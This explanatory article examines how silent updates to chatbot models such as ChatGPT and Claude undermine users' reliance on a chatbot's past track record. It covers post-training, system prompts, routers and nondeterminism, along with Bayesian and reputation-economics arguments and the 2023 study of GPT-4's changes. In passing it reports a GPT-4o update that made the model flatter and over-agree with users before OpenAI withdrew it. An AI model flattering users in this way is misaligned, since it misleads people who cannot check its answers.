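# Silent AI model updates and what they do to a chatbot's track record

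## What a chatbot's name refers to and what can change behind it

Someone asks the free version of ChatGPT tax questions in late May 2026, and an accountant checks the answers and finds them sound. Those answers come from a model called GPT-5.5 Instant. If the same person asks the free version similar questions in late October, the answers come from GPT-6 Luna, which began to reach free accounts on October 8, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

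ChatGPT is a chatbot. A person types a message, and a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, generates a reply. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic runs a similar product, Claude. Both companies change the systems behind these names many times a year. A silent update is a change made under the same product or model name without telling users at the time. People judge a chatbot largely by its track record, the past successes and failures they have seen or heard about, but after a silent update that record describes the earlier version. An outdated record does little harm to users who can check each new answer, but many users can't, and that is often why they asked the chatbot.

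### The layers behind an answer

The lowest layer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words the model is likely to produce next. Most of what they encode comes from pre-training, the initial training on an enormous amount of text. According to the 2023 essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pre-training takes months for the largest models and is so expensive that developers never repeat it. A newly pre-trained model can differ from its predecessor in knowledge, reasoning and manner, but companies usually launch it under a new name, which gives users a chance to notice the change.

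Post-training then adjusts the same weights, and it happens much more often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure in some detail. Engineers first train the pre-trained model on ideal answers that people or existing systems wrote. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, others measure whether users like the answer, and their relative weighting shapes how the finished model behaves. In just under a year, OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. A user might have noticed a warmer tone or a greater readiness to agree, but the name on the screen stayed GPT-4o throughout.

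A system prompt is a block of company instructions that comes before the user's first message. Rewriting it requires no training, so a company can do it in hours. Late one Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt to curb the flattery that a GPT-4o update had introduced. Withdrawing the update itself took about 24 hours. A system-prompt change can still have broad effects. One on January 22, 2026 made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. ChatGPT does not normally display these instructions, so users see only their effect on the replies.

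A chatbot's settings can also change. Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate work a model generates before it replies, and sampling settings control how much chance affects the choice of each word. Effort matters enough that in an early system card (a safety and testing document) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted performance as a curve across effort levels instead of giving a single score. ChatGPT users can choose a level, but OpenAI decides how much work each level involves. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally lowered a third, called Extended. For 25 days, users who selected Extended got less reasoning effort than before under the same label. OpenAI restored Extended on February 4 and explained the changes in its release notes that day.

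Memory and tools supply material that the model did not learn in training, such as notes from earlier conversations, search results and files. Memory can change just because the user keeps talking, without any action by the company. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Some tool changes are obvious, as when OpenAI removed canvas, an editing workspace, from GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. Others change the evidence behind an answer but not the interface. The November 24, 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* for software developers announces healthcare configurations of existing models. Each pairs a model with a harness, the surrounding software that manages instructions and tools, and sends web searches to a dedicated index of medical sources. A model with unchanged weights could therefore answer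 a medical question differently.

A router chooses which model answers each message, so a single conversation may contain answers from two models. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had used a router to send the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models. It said that after updating GPT-5 Instant, it sent many of those parts to that model instead. Since March 2026 ChatGPT has switched paying users who use up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that does not appear in the menu. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT will name the active model when a user asks.

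The last layer is the hardware and software that run the model, which ordinary users are least able to inspect of any layer. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster for developers without changing its weights. Engineers intend such work to leave the answers unchanged, but it doesn't always. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to developers, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how both models handled pictures, and it advised customers who used images to rerun their tests. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* acknowledges that the request router, safety classifiers (programs that screen messages for harmful content) and sampling logic can change around a model with fixed weights, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in what users observe.

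### Snapshots, aliases and the two doors to a model

Software developers reach these models through a programming interface, or API, where names can be far more exact. A snapshot is a fixed version, often identified by a date, that the provider promises not to change. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. OpenAI explained why it offered both in a 2023 blog post, which a user quotes in the developer-forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. It said that most metrics had improved in the new release, but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". A developer who had built on the old version could keep using it under the name gpt-4-0314, while the name gpt-4 switched to the newer one.

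The clearest example of how often an alias can change is chat-latest, which gives developers the model that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI released it on May 5, 2026 and pointed it at a new version on May 28, June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24. On the July 2026 version of its *Chat Latest* page, OpenAI warned that it would update the underlying snapshot regularly, and it listed no dated version that a developer could keep using. Other aliases do let developers stay on an older version. When OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini to a December 2025 snapshot in January 2026, it told developers which dated name would still give them the October one.

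The form of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic calls it "a common misconception" that the newer dateless names drift to the latest version, and promises not to update the weights or configuration behind them. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that the older aliases typically moved within a week of a new release, and recommended exact versions for products in use.

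Even a pinned version can be withdrawn by its provider. On May 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave developers about three months' notice that gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest would shut down on August 10.

People who use the chat app mostly lack these options. The app also adds its own system prompt, memory, tools and router, so a developer who sends a question straight to the API under the same model name may get a different answer. Sometimes the weights differ too. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into the Chat part of ChatGPT and left the previous one running in Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks and programming. From that day, a good record with one version was the record of a model related to the other but not identical to it. Both were called GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month, as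 August and July.

### Capability and behavior

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes a model's capability, which is what it can do under some prompt, from its behavior, which is what it does in response to a given prompt. A model that can solve a problem may still fail when someone phrases the request in a particular way, and post-training can both bring out an ability and suppress it. According to the essay, capability comes from pre-training, which developers do not repeat, while behavior depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is inexpensive and done regularly. A model's behavior should therefore vary a good deal over the months while its capability stays roughly the same.

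OpenAI made the same split when it tested the August versions of GPT-5.6. It measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to find an upper bound, and safety behavior at the lowest effort, because that setting covers the vast majority of use. Neither set of results measures how likely a typical user is to get a right answer to a tax question.

The division between the two stages has become somewhat less clear since 2023. Developers now put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, and it seems to have made models better at mathematics and programming, which is hard to describe as only a change of manner. The weaker claim still holds that a routine post-training update can change behavior without adding or removing much ability. The essay concedes that this is "little comfort" to users whose workflow depended on the old behavior, since the workflow breaks even if a new prompt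 would bring the ability back. Users who cannot check the answers won't know that they need a new prompt.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot can answer the same question differently even when nothing about it has changed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Developers can often reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should in theory always produce the same output.

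In practice, a model set to always pick the most probable token often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The lab summed the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how the software splits up its long sums. Other people's traffic therefore slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

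Engineers can remove this effect by writing routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published some, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building them into SGLang, a program for running models. People who run their own models can use these routines, but customers of a commercial service depend on what the provider chooses. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at its release in September 2026, does not even let developers set the temperature.

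One bad answer is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has changed. Suppose a chatbot gets a certain kind of question wrong one time in ten, and a user thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company has swapped in a version that errs twice as often. A single wrong answer should raise that estimate to about 18 percent. Asking a few more times doesn't settle the question, because an unchanged chatbot will give at least one wrong answer in five tries 41 percent of the time.

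Researchers face this difficulty too. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface, three to five times each. The interface showed no fixed version identifiers, so the study identified each model by its visible name and the time. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the paper took to suggest a silent change in infrastructure. There may have been one, but identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, and the paper lists ordinary randomness among the causes that an outsider cannot tell apart. Two days of results for one function are not enough to show whether the cause was a silent change or randomness.

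### Four kinds of change

People who complain that a chatbot "got worse" tend not to distinguish between silent updates, announced updates, faults and replacements. These changes differ in whether the company told anyone, whether it meant to make the change, and whether the name stayed the same.

OpenAI probably made a silent update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. In June 2025 it wrote in its model release notes that it was rolling back a snapshot deployed less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The notes have no entry for the deployment, so their readers would have learned of the new version only from its removal. The missing entry doesn't prove the update was silent, because the notes also lack an entry for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI announced prominently.

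The announcement of the August update gave users only some information about what had changed. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) prints old and new answers side by side. It also reports that, on the company's own test of financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 68 percent less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Because that was the baseline, subscribers who had used the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in July could not tell from the figure how much their own chatbot had changed.

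A fault, such as the image-encoding bug, is a change that the company did not intend and will normally reverse once it finds it. A deliberate change can include a fault. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI meant to shorten thinking time at two levels but shortened it at three. Without an explanation, a user cannot tell a fault from a silent update while the fault lasts. The two call for different responses, because a record earned before a fault may become good evidence again after the repair.

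Users may not notice that a model has been replaced, even when the new one has a different name. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with GPT-5.3 Instant or one of the GPT-5.4 models. Someone who returned to an old thread would see their earlier exchanges, but a different model would answer their next message. Whether they see this as a replacement depends on which name they use. A developer who typed "gpt-5.1" into a program knows the model by its version number, while someone who asked ChatGPT a tax question knows it by that name, which has not changed.

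## What past performance can show after a model has changed

Someone who knows ChatGPT only by name is likely to credit that name with every good answer they have had from it. Whether those answers still count as evidence after an update depends on why a track record deserves trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up that question in *Experts* (2001), where he asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. His novice has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to use them, and won't become an expert before having to decide. A person who asks a chatbot about tax is often in this position.

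### Why novices rely on track records

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the experts' arguments, the views of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past track records. He suggests track records may be the best of them. Arguments rest on premises the novice usually can't assess. A novice can still notice which expert answers objections more readily, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The warning applies more strongly to chatbots, which reply quickly and fluently whether or not the content is right.

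Agreement between experts can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose one expert has endorsed a claim. A second endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the chance that the second expert would agree if it were true, divided by the chance that they would agree if it were false. A blind follower of the first expert would agree in either case, so both chances are 100 percent, the ratio is 1, and the odds don't change. Similarly, a friend who confirms a chatbot's tax advice adds no evidence if they are only repeating what the same chatbot said.

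One difficulty with track records is that a novice who can't judge today's answer could not have judged last year's either. Goldman replies that many questions become easier with time. In 2000, most people could only have guessed whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A car owner who could not have named the right repair can see afterwards that the car runs. An expert who is repeatedly right about such questions, especially ones with many possible answers, is unlikely to be guessing. The novice can infer that the expert has special information and a method for using it, without knowing much about either. Goldman says that novices will only occasionally know the records of the experts in a dispute, or be able to find them out.

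The inference also requires that whoever earned the record is the one answering now. This is usually safe to assume with people, because an accountant doesn't lose her training overnight. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019), a paper on learning from partly reliable sources, makes the assumption explicit when it discusses how to estimate the reliability of a pregnancy test, which it assumes "for simplicity's sake" is stable over time.

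In one of Goldman's examples, a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the passing traffic, and he has some reason to believe the descriptions. When he opens his eyes, he sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. New information about a speaker can quickly undo trust in this way, but a chatbot's user doesn't get such information after a silent update. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how the user's mental model stays anchored to an earlier state of the system, while updates can weaken the justification for relying on the system.

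### How soon a record goes out of date

As a rough estimate, if updates arrive at random at a steady rate of r a month, the chance that a version is still in place after t months is e^(−rt). OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about eleven and a half months, so r is about 0.43. At that rate, the chance is 65 percent after one month, 27 percent after three and 7 percent after six.

Most people form their impression of a chatbot gradually, so part of the record is always recent. If the record is collected evenly over T months, the expected share from the current version is (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT), which is about 36 percent over six months and about 19 percent over a year. A user who remembers a year of good answers would, on average, have received about four fifths of them from versions no longer in use.

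Goldman's way of checking experts makes the problem worse because it requires waiting for the outcome. If a chatbot gives tax advice in April and a letter from the tax office shows in October whether the advice was right, there is about a 7 percent chance that the same version is still in use.

These figures are rough. Companies don't schedule updates at random, and if OpenAI had spaced its five evenly, about 2.3 months apart, no version would have lasted three months. Clustered updates would make long gaps more common than the formula implies. Five updates are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. A 95 percent confidence interval for r would put the chance of a version lasting three months anywhere from about 5 to 65 percent. OpenAI also counted only major updates focused on personality and helpfulness. Counting changes to system prompts, routers and settings as well would lower the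 chance that nothing had changed.

### How much weight an old record deserves

Suppose a chatbot answered 90 of 100 tax questions correctly before an update. A common way to estimate its accuracy from this record starts with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before any answers come in. After s right answers and f wrong ones, the expected accuracy on the next question is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). For the full record, this is 91/102, or about 89 percent.

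If the user thinks an old answer should count a tenth as much as a new one, the record is equivalent to nine right and one wrong. The expected accuracy is then 10/12, or about 83 percent. The table gives the results for other weights, with the range that has a 95 percent chance of containing the true accuracy.

| Weight on the old record | Counts as | Expected accuracy | 95 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
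| Full | 90 of 100 | 89% | 82–94% |
| One half | 45 of 50 | 88% | 78–96% |
| One tenth | 9 of 10 | 83% | 59–98% |
| None | no answers | 50% | 2.5–97.5% |

The estimate drops from 89 to 83 percent because the uniform prior has an average of 50 percent, and a shorter record pulls the estimate less far from that average. The drop doesn't mean that updates tend to make chatbots worse. The change in the range matters more. A user who gives the record full weight can be fairly sure that the chatbot is right at least four times in five, but a user who gives it one tenth of that weight can only just be fairly sure of three times in five.

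The right weight for the old record depends on how far updates usually move accuracy, which is a guess without repeated tests. A record of n answers with accuracy p has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. For 90 right out of 100, this is 0.0009, or a standard deviation of three percentage points. If updates typically shift accuracy up or down by nine points, they add a variance of about 0.0081. The total is then 0.009, the same as for a record of ten answers, so the old record should count for roughly one tenth. If the expected shifts are about three points, it should count for one half.

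Old records can also make a chatbot look worse than it now is. If the chatbot had got 30 of the 100 questions right, giving that record one tenth of its weight would raise its expected accuracy only from 30 to 33 percent, but the top of the range would rise to about 61 percent. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported an update of this kind to GPT-4o in March 2025. The new version had just reached second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers. Willison noted that its release notes amounted to a single tweet. Although votes measure preference rather than accuracy, someone who had given up on GPT-4o the year before now had a reason to try it again, but may well not have known that the model had changed.

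### What a fresh test costs

Users could avoid much of this guesswork by testing the new version, but a useful test is larger than most people would expect. Suppose the old version was right 90 percent of the time and the new one is right 80 percent of the time, so that its error rate has doubled. A tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The usual formula for the number of questions per version is

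n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. It gives about 200 questions for each version. Smaller changes cost much more to detect: a drop from 90 to 85 percent takes nearly 700 questions per version, and a drop from 90 to 88 percent takes more than 3,800.

Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed, because those that both get right or both get wrong drop out of the comparison. The number then depends on the balance between answers that go from right to wrong (negative flips) and answers that go from wrong to right. If the update causes only negative flips, about 80 questions are enough. If 12 percent of answers go from right to wrong and 2 percent go from wrong to right, the test takes about 110. If the two versions' errors are unrelated, using the same questions saves nothing, and the test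 again takes about 200.

Pairing is possible only for someone who saved questions and answers before the update, because a chat user can't question the old version once the company has replaced it. The new version may also be replaced before the user finishes testing it. A user who asked three test questions a day would need 67 days to get through 200, and at GPT-4o's rate of updates there would be about a 61 percent chance of another update in that time.

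Someone also has to mark the answers. A novice who could persuade an accountant to mark 200 answers would probably do better to ask the accountant the original question. An outside group could save work by running one test for many users, but its questions might differ from theirs in ways that affect the result.

### Whether an update voids the record

Since few users can run such a test, most have to decide how much to rely on the old record. The strictest rule is to discard it after any update. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when an AI system may rely on a claim, gives an example that supports this rule. A software agent checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field. The check may still be true of the earlier draft, but the paper argues that using it for the new one is unjustified. By the same reasoning, 90 correct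 answers from an old version are still facts about that version, but they don't justify relying on the new one.

The rule of discarding a chatbot's record after an update makes sense for a passport form, where one wrong field can make the whole application fail. It also suits a developer whose program breaks if the model formats a date differently. It is less suitable for judging accuracy over many tax questions, because an update may leave most of the answers unchanged. Someone who discarded the record and started again from a uniform prior would have to expect the updated chatbot to be right only half the time, even if it had been right nine times in ten the day before. The rule would also discard bad records, so a user who had caught the chatbot inventing tax deductions would have to ignore that when judging the next version.

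### How far one version resembles the next

A less drastic approach lets the record carry over to the new version to the extent that the two versions are alike. Goldman allows something similar for people. If a novice has verified that certain experts are good, and those experts train others, the novice can plausibly infer that the trainees have comparable information and methods. He adds in a footnote that some experts are better than others at passing on what they know, so it helps to know about the training.

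His two ingredients of expertise, a fund of information and a method for using it, correspond roughly to a model's pre-training and post-training. Each of the GPT-4o updates involved new post-training. If the versions shared the same pre-trained model, much of the information would have carried over. The updates could more easily change how the model used that information, such as whether it asked about a missing detail or admitted to being unsure. A model can get a tax question wrong because it lacks information or because it uses it badly, so a shared base justifies giving the old record some weight, but not full weight.

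Users can measure how closely a new version's answers match the old one's without knowing which answers are right. If the two versions give the same answer to 95 percent of a set of questions, their accuracy on that set can't differ by more than five percentage points. A novice who had saved 100 old answers could ask the questions again and count the conflicts without having an accountant mark the answers. The novice would still have to recognize when two differently worded answers disagree.

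Even an unchanged chatbot sometimes contradicts itself, so the count of conflicts would overstate the effect of an update. If 100 questions produced no conflicts, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. An update might also change answers only on a subject that the saved questions don't cover, such as pensions. So a high rate of agreement is good evidence about questions like the ones in the sample and much weaker evidence about others.

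### Whether the record belongs to the maker

Users might also treat the record as OpenAI's, reasoning that a company that was careful with one version will probably be careful with the next. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) notes that philosophers expect trustworthy experts to be conscientious as well as competent. A company could stay conscientious even as it updates its models.

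Economists have studied a similar question about sellers. In *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) distinguish between learning about a fixed quality and predicting what a seller will do. One of their examples of fixed quality is the film *Gigli*, which will never get better or worse, so earlier viewers' reports describe exactly what the next viewer will see. A restaurant owner, however, can switch to cheaper ingredients, and diners have to judge whether he is likely to. A snapshot is like the film, while a chatbot that changes under the same name is more like the restaurant.

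Steven Tadelis's *What's in a Name?* (1999) examines a more extreme case. In its model, a firm's only asset is its name, which carries its reputation, and customers can't see when the firm changes hands. Good names are valuable, and owners trade them. But there is no equilibrium, or stable pattern of behavior, in which only good owners buy good names. Roughly, if customers could take a good name as proof of a good owner, they would pay the firm well, and a bad owner could profit by buying the name. A good name therefore can't guarantee that its current owner is as good as the one who earned it.

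Firms' names still carry some information in these models. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), clients can't see when names are traded either, yet reputations rise after a success and fall after a failure. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2000) gives more reason to worry about the best names. In its model, competent firms are most likely to buy an average reputation and try to build it up, while inept firms do better by buying a high reputation and running it down, or by buying a low one.

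A company can tell customers about a change without destroying its reputation. *Observable Reputation Trading* models a market in which customers can see that a firm has a new owner and may want to leave. In equilibrium, good new owners buy from good old ones and keep the high-value customers. If AI companies are at all like these firms, the ones that make good updates have less to fear from announcing them than their silence might suggest.

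Firms can also change their names. McDevitt (2010), in *Names and Reputations*, found that a residential plumbing company with a record of complaints one standard deviation above the mean was 133.2 percent more likely to change its name than the average firm. If AI companies did the same with their models, the names of models with bad records would tend to disappear, and the names still in use would make the companies look better than they were. This is a reason to judge a company on all its models, including those it has retired.

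OpenAI keeps ChatGPT after each update and bears the consequences, which is a reason to trust it more than the owners in Tadelis's model who sell a firm's name and move on. But fear of losing customers only disciplines a seller if customers can tell when quality falls. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis discuss markets for expert advice, where it may be hard to judge whether the result is good even after the transaction. A seller may then be tempted to satisfy the buyer's expectations whether or not that is the right outcome. Novices who ask a chatbot about tax have the same difficulty judging the answer.

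OpenAI's May 2025 account of its testing gives some support for relying on a maker's record after its model has changed. Before releasing an update, the company ran it through sets of test questions, had experts try it by hand, checked its safety and gave it to a small number of users. It kept these practices from one update to the next, but their gaps remained too. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and in April 2025 it released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o although some of its expert testers had said that the behavior "felt" slightly off. It had also used its tests for hallucination (the invention of false information), which matter a good deal to someone with a tax question, more to track progress than to block launches. Afterwards it promised to treat hallucination and reliability as possible reasons to stop a launch.

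Bar-Isaac and Tadelis advise researchers to ask what a reputation is a reputation for. If several of a company's earlier versions had scored close to 90 percent on tax questions, a user would have good reason to expect a similar score from the next one, rather than the 50 percent implied by a uniform prior. General praise for the company's products would give much less reason to expect this. A maker's record also grows slowly, because each update is only one test of the maker's care, however many answers it produces. After five updates without a serious fault, someone who began with a uniform prior should still put the chance of a serious fault in the sixth at one in seven. OpenAI's record with GPT-4o was not that clean, since the company had to withdraw the April 2025 update within days.

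## The 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the dispute over them

In July 2023, three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley reported how updates had changed two models that OpenAI then used in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. Their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March 2023 version of each model with the June version. OpenAI offered both versions through its API as dated snapshots, so the researchers could send the same prompts to each. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce randomness.

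The results matter here because they show how much a model could change in three months. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what chatbots can do today. The table gives the scores from the revised paper, which covers eight tasks.

| Task | What counts | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling primes from composites | Correct | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
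| Counting "happy" numbers | Correct | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion questions | Answered | 97.6% → 22.1% | up 2 points |
| Writing code | Runs as delivered | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia passages | Exact match | 1.2% → 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% → 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
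| Visual puzzles | Exact match | up 2 points | up 2 points |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each improved on some tasks and got worse on others, often in opposite directions. James Zou, one of the three researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

### The prime-number test

The result that made the news came from the first version of the paper, which tested whether the models could tell that a number was prime. The test used 500 different numbers, all of them prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. A *Fortune* headline (Confino, 2023) described GPT-4's result as a fall from 98 to 2 percent on "a simple math problem", as if the researchers had asked one question many times.

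Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a program could score 100 percent on such a test by always printing "yes", or zero by always printing "no", without doing any arithmetic. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime too, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. They concluded that all four versions were mostly guessing and were "equally awful" at the task. In their view, the updates had changed the models' behavior by changing which answer each usually guessed, but the test gave no evidence of a loss of capability.

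Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that fine-tuning after March might have exposed GPT-4 to fewer primes and more composites, and so changed its default answer from "yes" to "no". This was speculation, since OpenAI had not disclosed the training data.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the combined set of 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. Citing the Princeton critique, they agreed that the June version was strongly biased toward answering "composite". But the March version scored much higher than the 50 percent a model would have gotten by calling every number prime.

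The two versions of the paper together imply a score for the composites alone, assuming that the models scored the same on the primes as they had before. The March version's 840 correct answers would have included 488 of the 500 primes and 352 of the 500 composites, or about 70 percent of the composites. The June version's 511 correct answers would have included 12 primes and 499 composites, or nearly 100 percent of the composites. The paper's breakdown of the June answers supports the second figure. Composites that the model labeled correctly made up 49.9 percent of the test, and primes that it called composite made up another 48.8 percent. The June version therefore answered "composite" 98.7 percent of the time (the paper misprints the sum as 99.7).

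The March version seems to have recognized about 70 percent of Chen and colleagues' composites but almost none of Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because the second set was much harder. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor used the same range but chose only products of two primes above 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit.

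Only about 5 percent of the composites in that range have no factor below 30, and about 67 percent are easy to recognize because they are even or end in 5. A program that called those easy numbers composite and everything else prime would get every prime right and score about 84 percent on the revised test, the same as the March version. The two teams' results are compatible, because the March version could have recognized the easy composites and still called nearly every hard one prime. The matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way, since many other mixtures of right and wrong answers give the same total.

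"Equally awful" is therefore fair for the hard numbers but not for ordinary ones. Asked about numbers picked at random, GPT-4 would have given useful answers in March, but in June it would have answered "composite" almost regardless of the number.

### Whether the written steps did any work

The prompts in the prime test included the instruction "think step by step", which often improves answers to problems that need reasoning. The March version of GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average. The June version averaged 3.9, roughly the length of "[No]", because it gave only an answer, without the steps. When the instruction was left out, the March version scored 59.6 percent and the June version 51.0 percent, a gap of about 9 points, compared with 33 when it was included. Chen and colleagues concluded that the missing steps explained part of the drop.

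Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the June version skipped the steps, but they doubted that it mattered. In a typical March response, the model listed every prime that might divide 19,997 and said that none did, without showing any divisions. They considered this an imitation of checking. They accepted that the line between real and pretended checking was unclear, but said that listing a remainder for each possible divisor would be clear evidence of reasoning.

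In the revised paper, the Stanford and Berkeley team defended the March version. They read its responses to eight randomly chosen numbers and found that the logic was mostly sound and seven of the conclusions were right. When they asked about 19,997 again, the model wrote out 33 divisions with their results, which is closer to the evidence the critics wanted.

But another response, which Chen and colleagues print in full, shows that written divisions did not always determine the answer. Asked whether 4,323 is prime, the March version wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder", although 3 × 1,441 is exactly 4,323. It made the same mistake with 11, again giving the correct quotient, 393. It concluded that 4,323 is prime despite having divided it by two of its divisors.

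The happy-number test gives better evidence that the steps helped. A number is happy if adding up the squares of its digits, and repeating this with each result, eventually produces 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. In each of the 500 questions, the models had to count the happy numbers in a short range, and the right answer was never more than four.

GPT-4 got 27.0 percent of these questions right in March and 32.0 percent in June when it was not told to think step by step. When it was, the March version got 83.6 percent and the June version 35.2 percent. The June version answered "one" most of the time, so its score is roughly what a fixed guess could achieve. The March version could hardly have reached 83.6 percent by guessing, and it did so only when it wrote out the steps.

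This result fits the distinction between capability and behavior fairly well. When neither version was asked for steps, the June version did at least as well as the March one. It had lost the tendency to write out its working when told to. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that getting the same capability out of the model now took slightly different prompts, but their essay does not report a new prompt that brought the steps back. Its argument that the ability survived rests mainly on the fact that companies do not repeat pre-training. The essay makes a strong case that the study had not shown a loss of ability, but a weaker case that no ability was lost.

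### Format failures in both directions

The code test shows more clearly that a model's behavior can change separately from its ability. The researchers took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, asked for "the code only", and sent each response straight to the site's automatic judge. In March, the judge accepted 26 of GPT-4's responses. In June it accepted only five, and it often rejected the others because GPT-4 had wrapped its code in Markdown marks, the symbols that make a chat window display text as code. The judge could not run a response that included them.

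Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had not checked whether the code itself was correct, so the model was penalized for adding formatting meant to be helpful. Simon Willison also complained that much of the criticism was based on these formatting marks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Research paper suggests OpenAI’s GPT-4 may have become less accurate* (2023). Chen and colleagues then removed the extra text and ran the test again. In the new results, GPT-4's score rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June, and GPT-3.5's rose from 46 to 48 percent.

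GPT-4 solved nine more of the 50 problems in June than in March, but this gain may be due to chance. It would fall short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance if the June version also failed five or more problems that the March version had solved. The change in formatting was too large to be due to chance. A developer whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have seen most of it fail, while someone who copied the code from a chat window would probably have noticed no decline, and perhaps an improvement.

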